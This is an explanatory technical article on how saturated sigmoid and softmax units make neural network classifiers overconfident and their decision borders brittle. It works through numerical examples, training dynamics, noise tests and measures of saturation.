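# Brittle decision borders and overconfidence in saturated sigmoid classifiers

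## Sigmoid units, saturation and confidence

Brittle decision borders and overconfidence are two related faults of neural network classifiers. A classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a list of measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a probability. The border between two classes is brittle where it is so close to real inputs that a small change to one of them changes the classifier's answer. A classifier is overconfident when its probabilities are higher than the share of its answers that are correct.

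Both faults are easy to see in networks of sigmoid units, a common component of neural networks until the 2010s. A sigmoid unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. As the inputs change, the output rises gradually if the weights are moderate, but jumps almost like a switch if they are very large. A slight change to an input near the jump can then put it in the wrong class at close to full confidence. Large weights determine how steeply confidence changes at the border, but not how far the border lies from the data, and a classifier can do badly on one and well on the other.

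### The sigmoid and its slope

The logistic sigmoid is the function

s(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

The sigmoid turns any real number a into a number between 0 and 1, and its S-shaped curve passes through 0.5 at a = 0. Ting (2025), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, derives it from odds. If class 1 has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the logarithm of the odds can be any real number. A weighted sum of features can also be any real number, so one can set the two equal. Solving for p gives the sigmoid. An input of 2 means odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1.

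The slope follows directly from the output: it is s(a)(1 − s(a)).

| Input a | Output s(a) | Slope | Odds for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 148 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 22,026 to 1 |

The output rises by 0.49 between inputs 0 and 5, and by less than 0.007 between 5 and 10. The slope at 10 is about 5,500 times smaller than at 0. A unit is saturated when its output is so close to 0 or 1 that the slope is almost zero. The curve is symmetric, so a unit with input −10 is just as saturated, with an output near 0.

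Gain is the factor that multiplies a sigmoid's input, and in a network the weights supply it. In a unit with a single feature x and a weight of 1, moving x from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the output from 0.475 to 0.525. With a weight of 50, the same move raises it from 0.007 to 0.993. The slope at the centre with respect to x is the gain divided by four, so it increases from 0.25 to 12.5. The transition band, where the probability goes from 1% to 99%, shrinks from 9.2 units of x to 0.18. With the larger weight, the slope falls to about 0.002 by x = 0.2. A large weight therefore makes the sigmoid steep near its centre and nearly flat on either side.

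### A classifier with one hidden layer

A hidden layer is a row of units between the input and the output. Let x be the list of features. Hidden unit j has one weight per feature, collected in wⱼ, and a bias bⱼ, a constant that shifts the point at which the unit switches. Its output is

hⱼ = s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ·x means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up. The output layer takes the hidden values h and computes one score per class, with weights vₖ and biases cₖ of its own:

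zₖ = vₖ·h + cₖ

These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

Suppose three classes have the logits 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and its probability, 93.6%, is the confidence. Tripling the output weights and biases changes the logits to 12, 3 and 0, which leaves the predicted class the same but raises the confidence to 99.99%. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between their logits.

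Some networks, especially older ones, have a separate sigmoid on each output instead. Those outputs need not add up to 1, so all of them can be close to 0, which a user can read as "none of these". Softmax doesn't allow this, because its outputs always add up to 1.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss on labelled examples. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. If the first class is the true one, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.066 and the tripled logits a loss of 0.00013. If the second class is the true one, the losses are 3.1 and 9.0. So larger weights lower the loss on examples that the network gets right and raise it steeply on those it gets wrong. Once the network gets every training example right, cross-entropy alone no longer limits the weights. Ting points this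 out for the simplest case, where a line separates the classes perfectly and the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, keeps the weights finite by adding the sum of their squares, times a constant λ that the developer chooses, to the loss. Each training step then also pulls every weight toward zero.

Whether saturation hinders learning depends on where it occurs and on the loss. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. At a sigmoid output with cross-entropy, the factor s(1 − s) cancels, and the derivative with respect to the logit is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 or 0. A wrong prediction made with 99.99% confidence therefore still produces almost the largest possible correction. With squared error, the factor remains and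 the correction is close to zero. For hidden units, the derivative for wⱼ contains the factor hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) whatever the loss. A hidden unit with a total input of 10 gets about 1/5,500 of the correction that it would get from the same error at an input of 0.

### Borders, distances and confidence

The decision border is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. The distance to the border, for a given input, is the length of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. With a single sigmoid unit as the whole classifier, the border is the flat surface where w·x + b = 0, and the distance has an exact formula, which *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves as a lemma:

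distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input (1, 1), the total input to the sigmoid is 2 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the distance to the border is 0.4 and the confidence is 88%. Multiplying the weights and the bias by five raises the total input to 10 and ‖w‖ to 25. The confidence rises to 99.995%, but the border does not move and the distance is still 0.4. Very high confidence is therefore no evidence of a safe distance unless one also knows the gain.

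When hidden layers bend the border, there is in general no such formula for the distance to it. Researchers instead search for the smallest change to the input that alters the class. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on combining several searches of this kind, treats the result as only an estimate. If a search finds a change of length 0.3, the border is at most 0.3 away, but it may be closer at a point the search missed.

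An adversarial perturbation is a small input change that someone has searched for in order to cause a wrong prediction. Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its length, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the norm part of the definition. If each of 10,000 pixels changes by 0.01, the change has length 0.01 under the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate, and length 1 under the Euclidean norm.

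A classifier can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Ting gives the example of a classifier trained only on stars and galaxies. It may label a quasar as one or the other with a probability close to 1, because it learned only what separates the two classes, not what members of each look like.

Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. A well-calibrated classifier is right on about 900 of every 1,000 predictions it makes with 90% confidence. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so it cannot be measured from a single one.

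### Duch's statement of the problem

In *Coloring black boxes* (2018), a paper he had presented at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2003, Włodzisław Duch traced overconfidence to the size of the weights. Very large weights in a sigmoid network, he wrote, create "almost step-like functions" and with them sharp decision borders. Such borders "may be brittle", and the network will then do poorly on new data. When it misclassifies an input, it also gives the wrong class a probability close to 1, as he illustrated by adding noise to the inputs of small trained networks.

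A step-like unit makes a border sharp by construction, but the border is brittle only if it also runs close to the data. The size of the weights does not determine whether it does, as the five-fold scaling above shows.

Duch also noted that a network can get stuck with saturated units that cover two classes, and that training repairs this slowly because the gradients are small. His remedies were to restart from new random weights, to shrink all the weights to bring the units out of saturation, or to add random numbers to the weights.

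He was just as concerned with how people compare networks. Suppose two classifiers make the same ten errors on a problem with two classes, and the first gives the wrong class a probability of 99% each time while the second gives it 51%. Their accuracy is identical, but the cross-entropy over the ten errors is 46.1 for the first classifier and 7.1 for the second. A hospital that sends every prediction with a probability below 90% to a doctor would catch all ten errors of the second classifier and none of the first.

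The second classifier is therefore better only if its correct answers come with confidence clearly above 51%. If all its predictions come out at 51%, the doctor has to look at every case. Ten errors at 99% confidence also don't prove bad calibration by themselves. A well-calibrated classifier would be expected to make ten errors in 1,000 such predictions, but only one in 100. Duch adds that overall accuracy doesn't show where the errors lie. If they all fall in one remote region of the inputs, the overall figure overstates accuracy there and understates it elsewhere.

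### Where sigmoids remain

Hidden sigmoid units are rare in modern networks, according to Ting, who attributes this to their small slope. As the training signal travels back from the output, each sigmoid layer multiplies it by at most 0.25, so ten layers reduce it to at most about a millionth of its original size, ignoring the effect of the weights. Most networks instead use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs a for positive a and 0 otherwise, or a smooth variant of it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for every positive input.

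Language models also moved away from sigmoid units. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), the original transformer (the architecture behind these models) used ReLU, BERT and the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models used a smooth variant called GELU, and modern models widely use SwiGLU. SwiGLU contains a sigmoid s, inside a factor of the form a·s(βa). The sigmoid can saturate, but for large positive a the factor is close to a, so it does not level off. When β is large, the sigmoid approximates a step and the factor approaches a ReLU.

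Sigmoids are also still used as gates, units whose output, between 0 and 1, multiplies another signal to let it through or hold it back. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, use gates to control what they keep in memory. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) explains that saturation can further weaken a learning signal that is often already faint when it reaches these gates. *ReGLA* (2025) addresses the same problem in gated linear attention, a substitute for a transformer's attention layers that needs less computation, by adding a second gate that keeps the slope higher when the output is near 0 or 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a sigmoid gate in the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5, a language model from Alibaba, and reports that such a gate cuts the share of attention that goes to the first token of a text from 46.7% to 4.8%.

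Saturated gates cause a different problem from the confident errors Duch described. A gate near 0 or 1 is often working as intended, but it can hardly learn anything else. Confident errors concern the output layer, where the older functions are still standard. According to Ting, the usual choice is a sigmoid for two classes and softmax for several, whatever units the hidden layers use. A ReLU network's softmax can therefore still saturate, and the network can assign 99.99% probability to a wrong answer.

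Softmax can also saturate inside a network. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) offers this as a plausible cause of unstable training in transformers, where growing weights in the attention layers inflate the logits. At the output, the gradient of a saturated softmax is tiny but never zero in exact arithmetic. However, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) show in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that standard code rounds the gradient of the target logit to zero once that logit is much larger than the others. With two classes and 32-bit numbers, this happens when the target logit leads by about 17.

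## How a small change in the input produces a confident wrong class

### The width of the transition band

Since the total input w·x + b of a single logistic unit is the log-odds of class 1, it is ln 99, or about 4.595, where the probability is 99%, and −4.595 where it is 1%. Moving the input straight across the border, in the direction of w, raises the total input by ‖w‖ for every unit of distance. Getting from 1% to 99% therefore takes a distance of

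width = 2 ln(99) / ‖w‖ ≈ 9.19 / ‖w‖

This is the width of the transition band, and the border runs along its middle.

Multiplying w and b by a positive constant c makes the band c times narrower but leaves the border in place, because c(w·x + b) is zero for the same inputs as w·x + b. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the band is 1.84 wide, and the input (1, 1), which is 0.4 from the border, lies inside it. If the weights and bias are five times as large, the band is 0.37 wide, and the same input lies outside it.

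In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, Tanay and Griffin (2018) consider an input's mirror image across the decision border, which the classifier assigns to the opposite class with the same confidence. The mirror image of (1, 1) is (0.52, 0.36), a distance of 0.8 away. If this change leaves the true class the same, the original classifier gets the mirror image wrong with 88% confidence, and the scaled one with 99.995%.

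To produce an error at 99% confidence, a change must reach the border and go at least ln(99)/‖w‖ beyond it. For the input (1, 1), the shortest such change has length 1.32 with the original weights and 0.58 with the scaled ones. Scaling the weights further cannot bring it below 0.4, the distance from (1, 1) to the border. Larger weights therefore shorten the change needed for a confident error, but not the change needed for an error of any kind.

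When an input has many features, small changes to each can add up to a large change in a unit's total input. If each feature can change by at most ε, the total input can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In *AND/OR Trade-off in Artificial Neurons*, Fontana (2021) applies this to sigmoid units whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and argues that when the sum of a unit's positive weights, P, is large, a change of 30% of P can move the unit from one flat end of the sigmoid to the other. If P is 20, that change is 6, enough to take the total input from −3 to 3 and the output from 0.05 to 0.95. If P is 4, the change is 1.2, which takes the total input from −0.6 to 0.6 and the output only from 0.35 to 0.65. Both outputs still cross 0.5, so a later layer that only checks whether the output is above 0.5 would respond to both units in the same way.

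### Hidden codes and jumps

In a network with a hidden layer, each hidden unit has a border, the flat surface (hyperplane) wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0. If the weights are large, the unit's output is almost exactly 0 on one side and almost exactly 1 on the other, except in a narrow band around the hyperplane. A layer of such units turns an input into a string of bits, its hidden code. Inputs on the same side of every hyperplane share a code and form a cell.

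The logits depend on the input only through the hidden outputs, so all inputs in a cell get nearly the same logits, the same class and the same confidence. The output can't be used to tell an input in the middle of the cell from one just outside the band at the cell's edge.

*A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, uses such switches as building blocks. With one feature x and a weight of 999, the sigmoid is nearly a step at x = −b/w. The chapter compares such a unit to an if-then-else statement that adds a fixed amount if x is past the step and nothing otherwise. Two steps with opposite output weights make a bump, and five pairs of units divide the range from 0 to 1 into five intervals, each with a freely chosen height. The result is a lookup table that, with enough pairs, can approximate any continuous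 function.

Saturation therefore does not prevent accuracy in principle. But the height in one interval does not limit the height in the next, so if the function to be learned is smooth, only the training data can keep neighbouring heights close.

When an input crosses the hyperplane of unit j and hⱼ goes from 0 to 1, the logit of class k changes by the output weight vₖⱼ, so the gap between classes k and m changes by vₖⱼ − vₘⱼ. This jump is the same whether the input moved by 0.01 or by 10, as long as it left the band and crossed no other hyperplane. Suppose there are two classes and the predicted one leads by 5, which gives a confidence of 99.3%. A jump of 3 against it reduces the lead to 2 and the confidence to 88% but doesn't change the predicted class. A jump of 10 gives the other class a lead of 5, again with 99.3% confidence.

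Ten units have 1,024 possible codes, but most of them may correspond to no input at all. With a single feature, ten switching points divide the line into at most 11 cells. With two features, ten lines divide the plane into at most 56. Duch (2004), in *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*, described the hidden outputs as a point in a cube with one dimension per unit, and noted that, depending on the parameters, inputs can reach only parts of it. (He studied networks of radial basis functions, which respond to the distance from a centre.)

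A cell can also contain no training data. Its logits are still sums of the same output weights, but training adjusted those weights to fit the occupied cells, so one of the sums can be large by accident. An input that moves into the cell then gets a confident answer.

A small change in the input is most likely to produce a confident wrong class where several hyperplanes lie close together, because a short step can cross all of them and their jumps add up. The hyperplanes may be nearly parallel, or they may intersect. For example, four cells meet where two lines cross in a plane, and a tiny step from one cell to the opposite one flips both bits.

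### A worked example with three classes

Consider a network with one feature x, two hidden units and three classes. The gain g is the same for both hidden units:

h₁ = s(g(x − 0.50))
h₂ = s(g(x − 0.52))

The logits are

A = 0
B = 10h₁ − 5
C = 10h₁ + 10h₂ − 10

With fully saturated units, there are three cells:

| Input | Code (h₁, h₂) | Logits A, B, C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, −5, −10 | A at 99.3% |
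| 0.50 to 0.52 | 1, 0 | 0, 5, 0 | B at 98.7% |
| above 0.52 | 1, 1 | 0, 5, 10 | C at 99.3% |

The code 0, 1 never occurs, because no number is both above 0.52 and below 0.50. Classes A and C each border only B. But an input that moves by 0.04, from 0.49 to 0.53, goes from A to C because it jumps over B's cell. If the classes were low, medium and high risk, the answer would change from low to high, with about 99% confidence before and after.

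The gain determines how much warning the confidence gives. Here are the predictions of a steep network with g = 1000 and a gentle one with g = 20:

| x | g = 1000 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A at 99.3% | A at 99.3% |
| 0.40 | A at 99.3% | A at 97.8% |
| 0.45 | A at 99.3% | A at 90.6% |
| 0.49 | A at 99.3% | A at 57% |
| 0.51 | B at 98.7% | B at 45% |
| 0.53 | C at 99.3% | C at 57% |

Both networks have the same decision borders. A and B tie when 10h₁ − 5 = 0, or h₁ = 0.5, which happens at x = 0.50 for every gain. B and C tie when h₂ = 0.5, at x = 0.52. The two networks therefore predict the same class for every input and have the same accuracy on any dataset.

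Suppose the true value of an input is 0.49 and its measurements have normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. About 69% of the measured values fall in A's region, 24% in B's and 7% in C's. If A is the true class, both networks are wrong 31% of the time. The steep network makes nearly all these errors at close to 99% confidence, while the gentle one makes most of them at less than 60%.

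If a user sends every prediction below 90% confidence to a person for review, that person would check all inputs between about 0.45 and 0.57 with the gentle network, but only two strips of inputs, each about 0.002 wide, with the steep one. At x = 0, both networks give 99.3% confidence, so the user could not tell them apart by looking at typical inputs far from any border.

The output weights also affect the confidence. They cap it, here at 99.3% for A and C, while the hidden gain determines how quickly it reaches that cap. Multiplying only the output weights and biases of the gentle network by ten raises its confidence at 0.49 from 57% to 99.3%. At 0.53, the scaled network predicts C with the same 99.3% confidence. A network with fairly gentle hidden units can therefore have the same fault if its output weights are large enough.

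Scaling the output weights and biases together never moves a class border, because it multiplies all logits by the same number. Scaling the hidden weights and biases together keeps each hidden unit's hyperplane in place but can move the class border. The example is a special case in which the border doesn't move, because the ties fall exactly where a hidden output is 0.5. If B's logit were 10h₁ − 2, A and B would tie at h₁ = 0.2, which happens at x = 0.431 with g = 20 and at x = 0.499 with g = 1000. As the hidden gain grows, class borders move onto the hidden units' hyperplanes, which may bring them closer to the data or take them further away.

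### Inputs for which every output is low

If each output has its own sigmoid, a small change in the input can also make the network reject every class. For example, a network could have the same hidden units but only classes A and C, with output s(5 − 10h₁) for A and s(10h₂ − 5) for C. When x is below 0.50, A's output is 99.3% and C's is 0.7%. Above 0.52, these values are swapped. Between 0.50 and 0.52, with g = 1000, both outputs are 0.7%, so moving x from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers A's output without raising C's.

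Softmax hides this because it turns the two logits in the gap, both −5, into 50% each, just as it would if both were 5. A program that picks the class with the larger output also hides the problem, since one of the two tiny outputs is usually slightly larger.

Duch found both kinds of failure in his small networks. He drew each input as a point in a polygon with one corner per class. An input for which only one output is high appears at that class's corner, and one for which all outputs are low appears at the centre. (So does one for which all outputs are equally high, which the plot alone can't distinguish.)

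One of his data sets contained 13 chemical measurements for each of 178 wines from three grape varieties. A network with 30 hidden units, trained on two thirds of the wines, classified those correctly, but several of the remaining wines landed near the centre. After he added slight noise to the measurements, lines of points appeared between the corners and the centre, as one would expect when one output switches off and no other switches on.

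Duch saw confident errors in a network with 30 hidden units that classified satellite images of soil, using 36 features and five classes. He took one input from each class and made 100 noisy copies of each. For three of the classes, all the copies stayed in the right cluster. Many copies of the other two inputs ended up near the centre, and others on the line to a wrong corner, where the only output clearly above zero belonged to a wrong class. Some fell in the middle of a wrong cluster. He concluded that even with the small weight penalty he had used in training, the network was too confident and had sharp borders close to the data.

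Five starting points in one network don't indicate how common unstable regions are, but they do show that the failure can be local. With the same weights, the network was stable around three inputs and unstable around two. A single figure for the whole network would average over that difference.

### Why training makes the weights grow

The cross-entropy of one example is ln Σₘ exp(zₘ − zₜ), where zₜ is the logit of the true class. If the network classifies the example correctly, zₘ − zₜ is negative for every other class. Multiplying all logits by a number c greater than 1 makes these differences more negative, so the loss falls. The derivative of the loss with respect to c is −Σₘ pₘ(zₜ − zₘ), which is negative as long as the other classes have any probability. If the network classifies every training example correctly, the total loss therefore falls toward zero as c grows and never reaches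 a minimum.

If the gentle network from the example is trained on three inputs, 0.49 with label A, 0.51 with label B and 0.53 with label C, it classifies all three correctly with a mean loss of 0.64. Multiplying the output weights and biases by ten lowers the mean loss to 0.009 without changing any prediction. Raising the hidden gain from 20 to 1000 instead has almost the same effect. Both changes cut the loss about 70-fold, but the borders are still only 0.01 from the training data.

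The loss on a misclassified example eventually grows in proportion to the scale c, so a data set with some unavoidable errors can have a finite best scale. The argument that the scale grows without limit assumes a network flexible enough to fit every training label, including wrong ones.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved how fast the weights grow when a linear classifier can separate the classes. After t steps of gradient descent, the length of the weight vector is roughly proportional to ln t, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles it. The loss falls as 1/t, much faster than the border drifts toward the position with the widest margin. The proof also covers the last layer of a deeper network if the hidden outputs stop changing and a linear classifier can separate them. According to Soudry and colleagues,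 these conditions can hold exactly if the last hidden layer is quantized (limited to a few discrete values). A layer of saturated sigmoids is nearly quantized.

They also trained an image classifier without regularisation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| | After 50 passes through the data | After 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight vector | 13.6 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
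| Errors on held-out images | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Loss on held-out images | 0.52 | 1.18 |

The network made fewer errors on held-out images, yet its loss on those images more than doubled because the remaining errors became much more confident. Dividing the loss by the error rate gives an upper limit on the average loss per error, which rose from 4.2 at first to 13.3 at the end. A loss of 4.2 means the network gave the true class a probability of about 1.5%, and a loss of 13.3 means about two in a million. Correct predictions also contribute to the total loss, so the actual errors were somewhat less extreme.

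Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, measured how much of training only enlarges the weights. They trained small networks on problems such as adding two numbers modulo 113, mostly without weight decay. Once the networks had fitted all the training examples, the updates lined up closely with the direction that scales up the weights. For the output layers, the cosine of the angle between the update and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions.

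Prieto and colleagues then removed the part of each gradient that points along the existing weights. A network trained this way reached 100% accuracy on new examples within 400 steps, in a setting where ordinary training without weight decay usually brought no improvement. So, at least on these tasks, scaling the weights lowered the training loss but hindered learning a better rule. Their networks used ReLU units, but the argument also applies to the output layer of a sigmoid network, because its logits are likewise proportional to its weights and biases.

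As Prieto and colleagues point out, a squared error applied to the logits doesn't keep falling as the logits grow, since logits that are too large overshoot their targets. But many older networks applied the squared error to sigmoid outputs instead. A sigmoid reaches a target of exactly 1 only at an infinite input, so larger weights still reduce the error.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects how far the weights grow. Plain gradient descent slows down as the gradients shrink. Adam, a common alternative, divides each gradient by a running average of its size, so a tiny gradient can still produce a full-sized step. The steps shrink only when the gradient falls below ε, a small constant in the divisor that is usually set to 10⁻⁸.

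Barron and colleagues tracked the growth with a corrected version of the loss that avoids rounding errors. Without weight decay, the lead of the true class over all others combined kept rising. With weight decay, it levelled off near ln(1/ε), which is about 18.4 for the usual setting of ε and corresponds to odds of a hundred million to one. Even with weight decay, the network can therefore be far more confident on its training data than any realistic error rate would justify.

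### Why a badly placed border stays where it is

Further training does little to move a border that runs too close to the data, because a correctly classified training example adds little to the loss even when it is close to the border. Tanay and Griffin show that with very large weights the logistic loss penalises only misclassified inputs, in proportion to their distance from the border. For a correctly classified input 0.4 from the border, the loss is 0.127 when ‖w‖ is 5 and 0.00005 when ‖w‖ is 25. For a misclassified input at the same distance, the loss is 2.1 when ‖w‖ is 5 and 10.0 when ‖w‖ is 25.

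The same thing happens in the three-class example. A training input at 0.49 with label A is only 0.01 from the border at 0.50. In the gentle network, the derivative of the loss on this input with respect to the bias of h₁ is 1.06, which pushes the border strongly away from the input. In the steep network, the derivative is 0.000003 because the network is already confident about the example and its hidden unit is saturated there.

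An actual error produces a large correction at the output, but little of it may reach the hidden units that determine where the border runs. Suppose an input at 0.53, which both networks assign to C, really belongs to A. The switching points of both hidden units would have to move beyond 0.53. For each hidden unit, the derivative with respect to its bias is the error passed back from the output, at most about 10 here, times h(1 − h):

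| | Gentle, g = 20 | Steep, g = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁: change in bias needed | 0.6 | 30 |
| h₁: derivative | 2.1 | 0.0000000000009 |
| h₂: change in bias needed | 0.2 | 10 |
| h₂: derivative | 1.4 | 0.00045 |

The steep network learns more slowly because its derivatives are smaller and its large biases have to change more. With plain gradient descent, the bias of h₁ would not move at all, because it is −500 and an update of around 10⁻¹² or smaller leaves it unchanged in 32-bit arithmetic. The same near-zero slopes can also cause a gradient-based attack to miss nearby errors.

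Adam partly compensates for this. It would give h₂ nearly full-sized steps, because 0.00045 is far above 10⁻⁸. With a step size of 0.001, though, changing the bias by 10 would take about 10,000 steps. The derivative for h₁ is so far below 10⁻⁸ that h₁'s steps would be about a ten-thousandth of full size. Once h₂ has moved, the input at 0.53 would fall into B's cell, which is still the wrong class.

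The output layer, by contrast, can still learn quickly from a confident error, but it can hardly separate the inputs 0.53 and 0.90 because both have the code 1, 1 and their logits differ by less than 0.001. Lowering C's logit to fix the error at 0.53 would also lower it at 0.90, where C may be correct. If the training data contain many examples of C in that cell and only one of A, the total loss is lower if the error remains.

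Rounding can stop learning altogether. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, accuracy on new examples stopped improving when the computed loss became exactly zero for a large share of the training set. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed this point and let accuracy rise further, but with small training sets it still came before accuracy on new examples had improved at all.

The starting weights can also make a large difference. Duch trained a network with three hidden units on the wine data 20 times from different random starting weights. After ten iterations, the best run had five errors and the worst had 71. In the worst run, one variety was well separated, but saturated units covered the other two together. Besides remedies such as shrinking all the weights, he suggested training for a while only on the inputs whose outputs lie near the middle of their range, where the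 gradients are larger. However, a training set may have no such inputs. In the steep network, for example, each hidden unit's output is between 1% and 99% only in a strip 0.009 wide.

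## Measuring how easily a trained network changes its answer

A developer who suspects these faults in a trained network can count its saturated units, add random noise to its inputs, or search for the nearest input that it misclassifies. Counting takes the least computation, but only the search estimates the distance to the decision border.

### Counting saturated units

To check a layer for saturation, one passes a fixed set of inputs through the network and draws a histogram of the layer's outputs. With sigmoid units, peaks at 0 and 1 indicate saturation.

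Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, tracked the outputs of sigmoid networks on 300 test images during training. In a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the last hidden layer's outputs soon fell almost to 0, while the other layers had mean outputs above 0.5. The last layer began to recover only after about 100 passes through the data, and with five hidden layers it never did. Glorot and Bengio suspected that the lower layers at first pass on little useful information about the class, so training reduces their influence by pushing the last layer's outputs toward 0, which saturates its units.

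The mean output alone can be misleading because it is 0.5 both when every unit outputs 0.5 and when half the units output 0 and the other half output 1. The standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 0.5, its largest possible value, in the second.

A simple measure of saturation is the share of sigmoid outputs below 0.01 or above 0.99, which correspond to total inputs beyond about ±4.6. The thresholds are arbitrary and depend on the type of unit. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a separate criterion for each type, such as an output close to −1 or 1 for tanh (an S-shaped function with that range) and an output near zero for ReLU.

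Rakitianskaia and Engelbrecht (2015), in *Measuring saturation in neural networks*, proposed a measure that needs no such threshold. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) describe it in *TFCheck*, a paper on automatic checks for training programs. One rescales the outputs to the range from −1 to 1, sorts them into B bins of equal width and computes

ρ = Σ |ḡ_b| N_b / Σ N_b

where ḡ_b is the average rescaled output in bin b, N_b is the number of outputs in it, and both sums run over all bins. Ten bins are enough. Fully saturated outputs give a value near 1, evenly spread outputs give about 0.5, and outputs that cluster around the middle give less. With an even number of bins, no bin mixes positive and negative values, so the binning makes no difference. For sigmoid outputs h, ρ is then the average of |2h − 1|.

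Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, built the measure into a debugging tool. The tool computes ρ for each unit from its recent outputs and counts the unit as saturated if ρ is close to 1, with a working threshold of 0.95. A unit with a constant output of 0.975 would just reach this threshold. By default, the tool warns the developer if more than half of a layer's units are saturated.

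However, ρ is close to 1 both for a unit that outputs 0 for every input and for one that switches between 0 and 1. Only the second can help create a border between those inputs. A developer can tell them apart by recording each unit's share of outputs near 0 and its share near 1.

One can also measure saturation from the slopes of a layer's units. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), an analysis of a neural network fit to particle-scattering data, defines a layer's saturation at a given input as one minus the average slope of its tanh units. For sigmoid units, with the slope rescaled to a maximum of 1, the same measure is the average of (2h − 1)², which differs from ρ only in using squares instead of absolute values.

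None of these statistics measures the distance to the border. In the three-class example from the previous section, the inputs 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 are each 0.01 from the nearest border in both the gentle and the steep network, but ρ over these inputs is 0.16 in the gentle network and 0.9999 in the steep one.

The result also depends on the inputs. For the inputs 0 and 1, ρ is 0.9999 in the gentle network too, because both are far from the switching points. ρ for the hidden layer also doesn't reflect the size of the output weights. Multiplying the gentle network's output weights and biases by ten makes it about as confident near the border as the steep network, but ρ stays at 0.16.

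Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, link hidden units more directly to the answer by measuring how far one unit's output must move, with all others fixed, before the predicted class changes. For a unit in the last hidden layer, this is the predicted class's lead over another class, divided by the difference between the unit's output weights for the two. At 0.49 in the steep network, A leads B by 5, and h₁ raises B's logit by 10 as it goes from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.5 in h₁ is enough. A sigmoid unit's output can't change by more than 1, so if the quotient is above 1 for every other class, that unit alone cannot change the answer.

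Suri and Evans used this quantity to guide searches for misclassified images on CIFAR-10. With a fixed limit on how much each image could change, a search that targeted only the most sensitive unit succeeded for 33% of the images. Trying the 16 most sensitive units one at a time raised this to 97.7%, almost the same as the 97.8% for a standard search against the whole network. But removing the most sensitive 20% of the units lowered robustness by three percentage points and accuracy by nine.

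### Adding noise: Duch's polygon plots

Noise tests examine the answers themselves. One makes copies of an input, adds a small random number to each feature and looks at how the outputs change. Duch plotted the results in the polygon described earlier, using a projection that amounts to

position = centre + Σₖ oₖ (cornerₖ − centre)

where oₖ is the output for class k. Each output pulls the point from the centre toward its own corner. With three classes, the outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0 put the point halfway between the first two corners.

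With four classes, the polygon is a square. If the outputs for two opposite corners are both 1, they cancel and the input also appears at the centre, so readers have to look up the actual outputs to interpret a point there.

For his main test, Duch trained networks with three hidden units on the wine data. He varied the regularisation constant α, which multiplies the penalty on the weights, and then added 5% Gaussian noise to the inputs:

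| α | Training inputs | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collapsed into the three corners | Some on the lines between corners and centre |
| 0.05 | Still very close to the corners | No longer near the centre |
| 1 | More spread out, with much lower confidence | Also less confident |
| 5 | More spread out, with much lower confidence | Almost all around the correct corners |

Without regularisation, the plot of the original wines looks perfect, with every wine in the right corner. Some nearby inputs produce no high output, but this is visible only when noise is added. Duch considered the lower confidence at α = 1 and α = 5 more realistic, because some wines of one variety resemble those of another. He also warned that a network with very strong regularisation starts to make errors.

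Noise can also reveal differences between networks that make the same number of errors. Duch compared two networks that each made one error on the training wines. With 2% noise, one tended to confuse the second and third varieties, while the other tended to confuse the first and second. If one kind of confusion is worse than the other, this difference could decide which network to use.

Duch also compared a radial basis function network with six Gaussian units, which made one error on the wine data, to a sigmoid network with six hidden units and α = 0.1, and added 15% noise to the inputs. The sigmoid network made fewer errors, but it placed many noisy copies close to the wrong corners, so it gave wrong answers for them with high confidence. The radial basis function network did not show this unexpected behaviour.

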